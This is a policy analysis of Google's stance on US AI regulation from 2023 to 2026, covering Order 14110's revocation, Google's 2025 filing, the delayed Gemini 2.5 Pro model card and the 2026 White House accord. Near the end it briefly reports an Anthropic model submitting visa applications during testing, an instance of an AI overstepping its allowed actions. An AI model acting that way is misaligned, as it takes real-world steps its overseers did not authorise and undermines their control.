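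Google's response to a specific bill making NIST's guidance or CAISI's tests compulsory would be more revealing. Support would suggest that Google valued the standards themselves, while opposition could reflect either a dislike of compulsion or a fair objection to the bill's details. Records of the consortium's work could show whether Google's staff argued for harder or easier tests. The best evidence would be what Google did if CAISI found a serious problem in a Gemini model shortly before its planned release and fixing it would delay the release.

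## The end of the order in January 2025 and what Google asked for next

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, for reasons that had little to do with AI. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, where Order 14110 appears between one on Covid-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In its opening section, Trump attacked diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", but did not mention AI.

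Trump signed a separate order on AI three days later. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The order also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan.

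### What the revocation ended for Google

Google no longer faced compulsory reporting, because the order underlying BIS's proposed quarterly rule had been revoked. The change was small in practice, since there had been only one survey and the revocation mostly spared Google future reports. The Defense Production Act also stayed in force, and a later president could use it to ask for the same information.

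The proposed rule on Google Cloud's foreign customers does not appear to have taken effect, but the emergency powers behind it remained in effect. In March 2025, Trump told the Speaker of the House that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity, which President Obama had declared in 2015, was still in force.

Much of Google's other business with the government did not depend on the order. The company's voluntary commitments predated it, and neither of Trump's January orders mentioned them. NIST's guidance was also voluntary. The budget office's two memoranda mattered more to Google as a supplier because they affected the terms on which agencies could buy its AI. Trump had asked for them to be revised, so they remained in place for the time being.

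Google does not appear to have commented publicly on the revocation, though a brief remark could easily have gone unreported. It had reasons to stay quiet, since criticism would have antagonised a new president and praise would have been hard to reconcile with Walker's statement of October 2023.

### The filing of 13 March 2025

Google explained what it wanted from the new administration in its 12-page *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), which answered the government's request for ideas for the action plan. The response does not mention Order 14110. It comes closest in a complaint about the previous administration's export rules and in a footnote citing one of the two budget office memoranda.

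Google took a new tone, writing that "for too long, AI policymaking has paid disproportionate attention to the risks" and that this was starting to change under Trump. It quoted Vice President JD Vance's call to "catch lightning in a bottle", from a Paris speech that Vance opened by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

Google's most direct criticism of Biden's policies concerned a rule on exports of advanced AI chips, which his administration had published in its last week. Google supported the rule's security goals but said it might impose "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". The rule was based on export control law and was separate from Order 14110, so this criticism doesn't show what Google thought of the order. In the same passage, Google asked the government to give adequate resources to BIS, which ran both the export controls and the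 AI survey.

On domestic regulation, Google wanted Congress to preempt state laws that affect frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. It wanted the government to regulate specific uses of AI through existing sector rules, and only where there was a demonstrated need. It wrote that technical standards would often be better than "specific terms or thresholds in law or policy" because they keep up with the technology. Google did not give the order's computing threshold as an example, but the criticism applies to it, because a fixed amount of computing power becomes a worse measure of danger as developers learn to build stronger models with less.

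Google did not ask the government to leave frontier models alone. It wrote that rapid progress, including progress towards artificial general intelligence, called for new federal work on national security risks. It wanted the Commerce Department and NIST to lead on:

- voluntary technical evaluations for major AI risks
- guidelines for security and for "responsible scaling", the practice of tightening safeguards as models become more capable
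- safety benchmarks and protective techniques, such as making models harder to tamper with
- support for private companies that evaluate AI

Google also proposed an international norm of "home government" testing, which it called "test once, run everywhere". An American developer would work with the US government on narrow tests of a model's most dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Other countries would accept the results and allow the model on their markets without repeating the tests.

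The proposal has merit, since few governments have the classified knowledge needed to test for these dangers, and repeating the tests would cost a lot and might reveal little. It would also help Google, which sells in many countries. But other governments would have to trust an American test of an American product, and the US government has a commercial interest in the product's success. Google did not say what should happen if a foreign government doubted the result.

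### Whether Google changed its position

The filing can be read as evidence either that Google wanted the same things under both presidents and changed only its wording, or that its policy positions changed with the administration.

Most of Google's main requests support the first reading. In 2023 it had asked for risk-based rules that sector regulators would enforce with technical help from NIST, and it asked for nearly the same in 2025. It still wanted alignment with ISO standards and public computing resources for researchers. It also repeated its argument from 2022 that developers often cannot see how other companies use their models. Even the complaint about too much attention to risk had a milder precedent in 2021, when Google told NIST to consider the harm that could come from not using AI.

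Google also asked Trump to keep some Biden policies that he had just put under review. It recommended "preserving existing risk-management guidelines" for national security uses of AI, including restrictions on use, minimum practices for high-impact uses, and the cataloguing and monitoring of AI systems. These match the headings of a framework that Biden's White House issued in October 2024 alongside a national security memorandum on AI. Order 14110 had commissioned that memorandum, and on his first day in office Trump had ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda. In a footnote, Google also cited with approval a budget office memorandum that came out of Biden's order, because it recommended that agencies buy compatible AI systems from several suppliers. Google would probably have left out both the recommendation and the citation if it had only wanted to please the new administration.

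Google gave up little by making these requests, though. The national security guidelines apply mainly to the agencies that use AI, and a supplier benefits from stable rules. In the same filing, Google objected to special purchasing requirements that apply "just because a system includes AI components". Removing those requirements would limit the extra scrutiny of vendors that Biden had wanted.

Google did harden its position on some points:

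| Issue | 2022 to 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Walker asked for a framework that avoided a patchwork | Congress should preempt state laws affecting frontier models |
| Responsibility for misuse | NIST should spell out the duties of developers and of companies that run their systems | Developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers or users |
| Control over model development | Walker was "not opposed" to a body that licensed large models | Governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on model development |
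| Disclosure | Promised public reports on major models | Supported model cards and technical reports, and opposed compulsory disclosure that reveals trade secrets or helps attackers |
| Fairness | Asked NIST for more guidance, and promised research on bias | Did not discuss bias or discrimination |

Some of these differences matter more than others. Walker's openness to licensing was only a spoken remark, and the sentence on checkpoints comes from a passage about foreign regulation. The position on disclosure is compatible with Google's 2023 promise to publish reports, because that promise was voluntary and Google was now objecting to certain legal requirements. The positions on preemption and responsibility for misuse changed more clearly in substance. On misuse, Google had gone from asking for clarity about who was responsible to saying that developers should not be responsible.

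Google's requests may have had causes other than the change of president. California's legislature had passed a bill on the safety of frontier models in 2024, and although the governor vetoed it, the bill showed that a single state could regulate the whole industry. The European Union was writing detailed guidance for general-purpose models when Google filed, and Google named the EU in its complaint about disclosure. Google might have asked a Democratic president for the same protections. It is harder to explain by state and European regulation why Google omitted bias. Trump had just called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and fairness had become a politically risky subject for a company seeking federal contracts.

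On balance, the first reading better fits Google's position on how to regulate AI, and the second better fits its tone and what it chose to leave out. Neither can be tested on the order's most important demand on developers, compulsory reports to the government, because Google seems to have taken no public position on them in 2023 and did not mention them in 2025. Its objection to "overbroad disclosure requirements" does not show whether it opposed these reports, because reports to BIS were confidential and would not have let competitors copy a product. The worry about giving attackers a roadmap would apply if the reports leaked.

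Google also published a short summary of the filing on its blog. The summary kept the requests on energy, exports, state laws and purchasing, and a line about developing protocols and benchmarks for frontier risks. It left out testing by home governments and the national security guidelines, so it makes Google look closer to Trump's position than the full filing does.

### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

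After compulsory reporting ended, outsiders depended on what developers chose to publish, usually a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In its March filing, Google had called model cards and technical reports "already an industry norm". On 25 March 2025, 12 days after the filing, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the release was experimental. She said Google had already safety-tested and red-teamed the model, and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Google published the card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release and before general availability. Several AI policy specialists criticised it for having too little detail to show whether the model was safe. Google published a fuller technical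 report in June.

Doshi's argument has some merit, because developers do learn from limited releases and a report on an unfinished model soon goes out of date. But "experimental" described only Google's plans for the product. Paying subscribers and outside developers could use it from the start, so any dangerous ability would have been available to them during those three weeks. Google had promised in July 2023 to publish reports on significant new releases, so its defence depended on not counting an experimental release as significant.

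The order never required a public model card, so the delay can't be blamed on the revocation. It is unclear whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was large enough for the reporting duty to cover it. If the duty had applied, officials could have seen Google's test results while the public waited. Voluntary disclosure left the timing and level of detail to Google, and both fell short of what outsiders wanted.

### The White House accord of September 2026

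In 2026, the Trump administration took more interest in the risks of frontier models but kept to voluntary measures. At the start of June, Trump signed an order titled Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The order let developers give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but gave the government no power to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Google had agreed in May to pre-release testing by CAISI. In August, Google and other large developers attended a White House meeting meant to clear up confusion about the rules (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

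On 29 September 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the leaders of Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes four commitments. Each company would build internal controls to track its models' dangerous abilities and stop the models from launching cyberattacks, and would put a dedicated team in charge of those controls. An outside auditor would check that the controls worked, and an independent board committee would review the auditor's reports and oversee repairs. Deutscher noted that the companies had already adopted several of these practices.

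Pichai was warmer about the accord than Walker had been about Biden's order. He called the moment "historic and consequential" and said that "the president has asked us as an industry to step up", according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). He had less reason for caution because the accord was short and entirely voluntary.

Pichai compared the new processes to the financial controls of large corporations. The comparison is useful, but it makes the accord look stronger than it is. American law requires listed companies to hire auditors, who follow public standards, and a separate oversight board inspects the auditors' work. The accord has no such system. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "all self-regulating".

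Critics and supporters disagreed about whether the accord was enough. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but noted that it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start.

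The signatories agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. Google and the others are to form their safety teams, hire their auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. As Stan pointed out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

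### How the accord compares with the order

| | Reporting duty, 2023 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Who is covered | Any company above the computing thresholds or planning to be | Six signatories |
| What companies do | Report training plans, protection of weights, red-teaming results and large clusters | Set up controls, a safety team, an outside audit and board review |
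| Who checks or receives the results | The Commerce Department, in confidence | An auditor the company hires, and a committee of its board |
| Safety standard | None | Minimum internal standards for controls |

Under the accord, Google has more to do inside the company, since signatories are supposed to have working controls and let an outside auditor check them. The audit could also ease Chaudhry's concern about relying on companies' own accounts, but the auditor's independence matters because Google will choose and pay the auditor.

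The government learns less under the accord than it did under the order. None of the four commitments requires Google to tell officials that it is training a larger model, where its clusters are or how it protects its weights. Testing by CAISI could give officials some of this information, but Google's testing agreement does not cover training plans.

In October 2026 the task force told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). This was prompted by an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during testing, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Officials learn from incident reports what has already gone wrong, whereas the reporting duty in Biden's order was meant to give them early warning.

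The accord comes close to the federal policy Google requested in March 2025, with company controls, technical standards and no new regulator, but it has not brought the preemption of state AI laws that Google wanted. Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal AI legislation, that Congress was deadlocked, and that states were still passing AI laws, mostly on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions.
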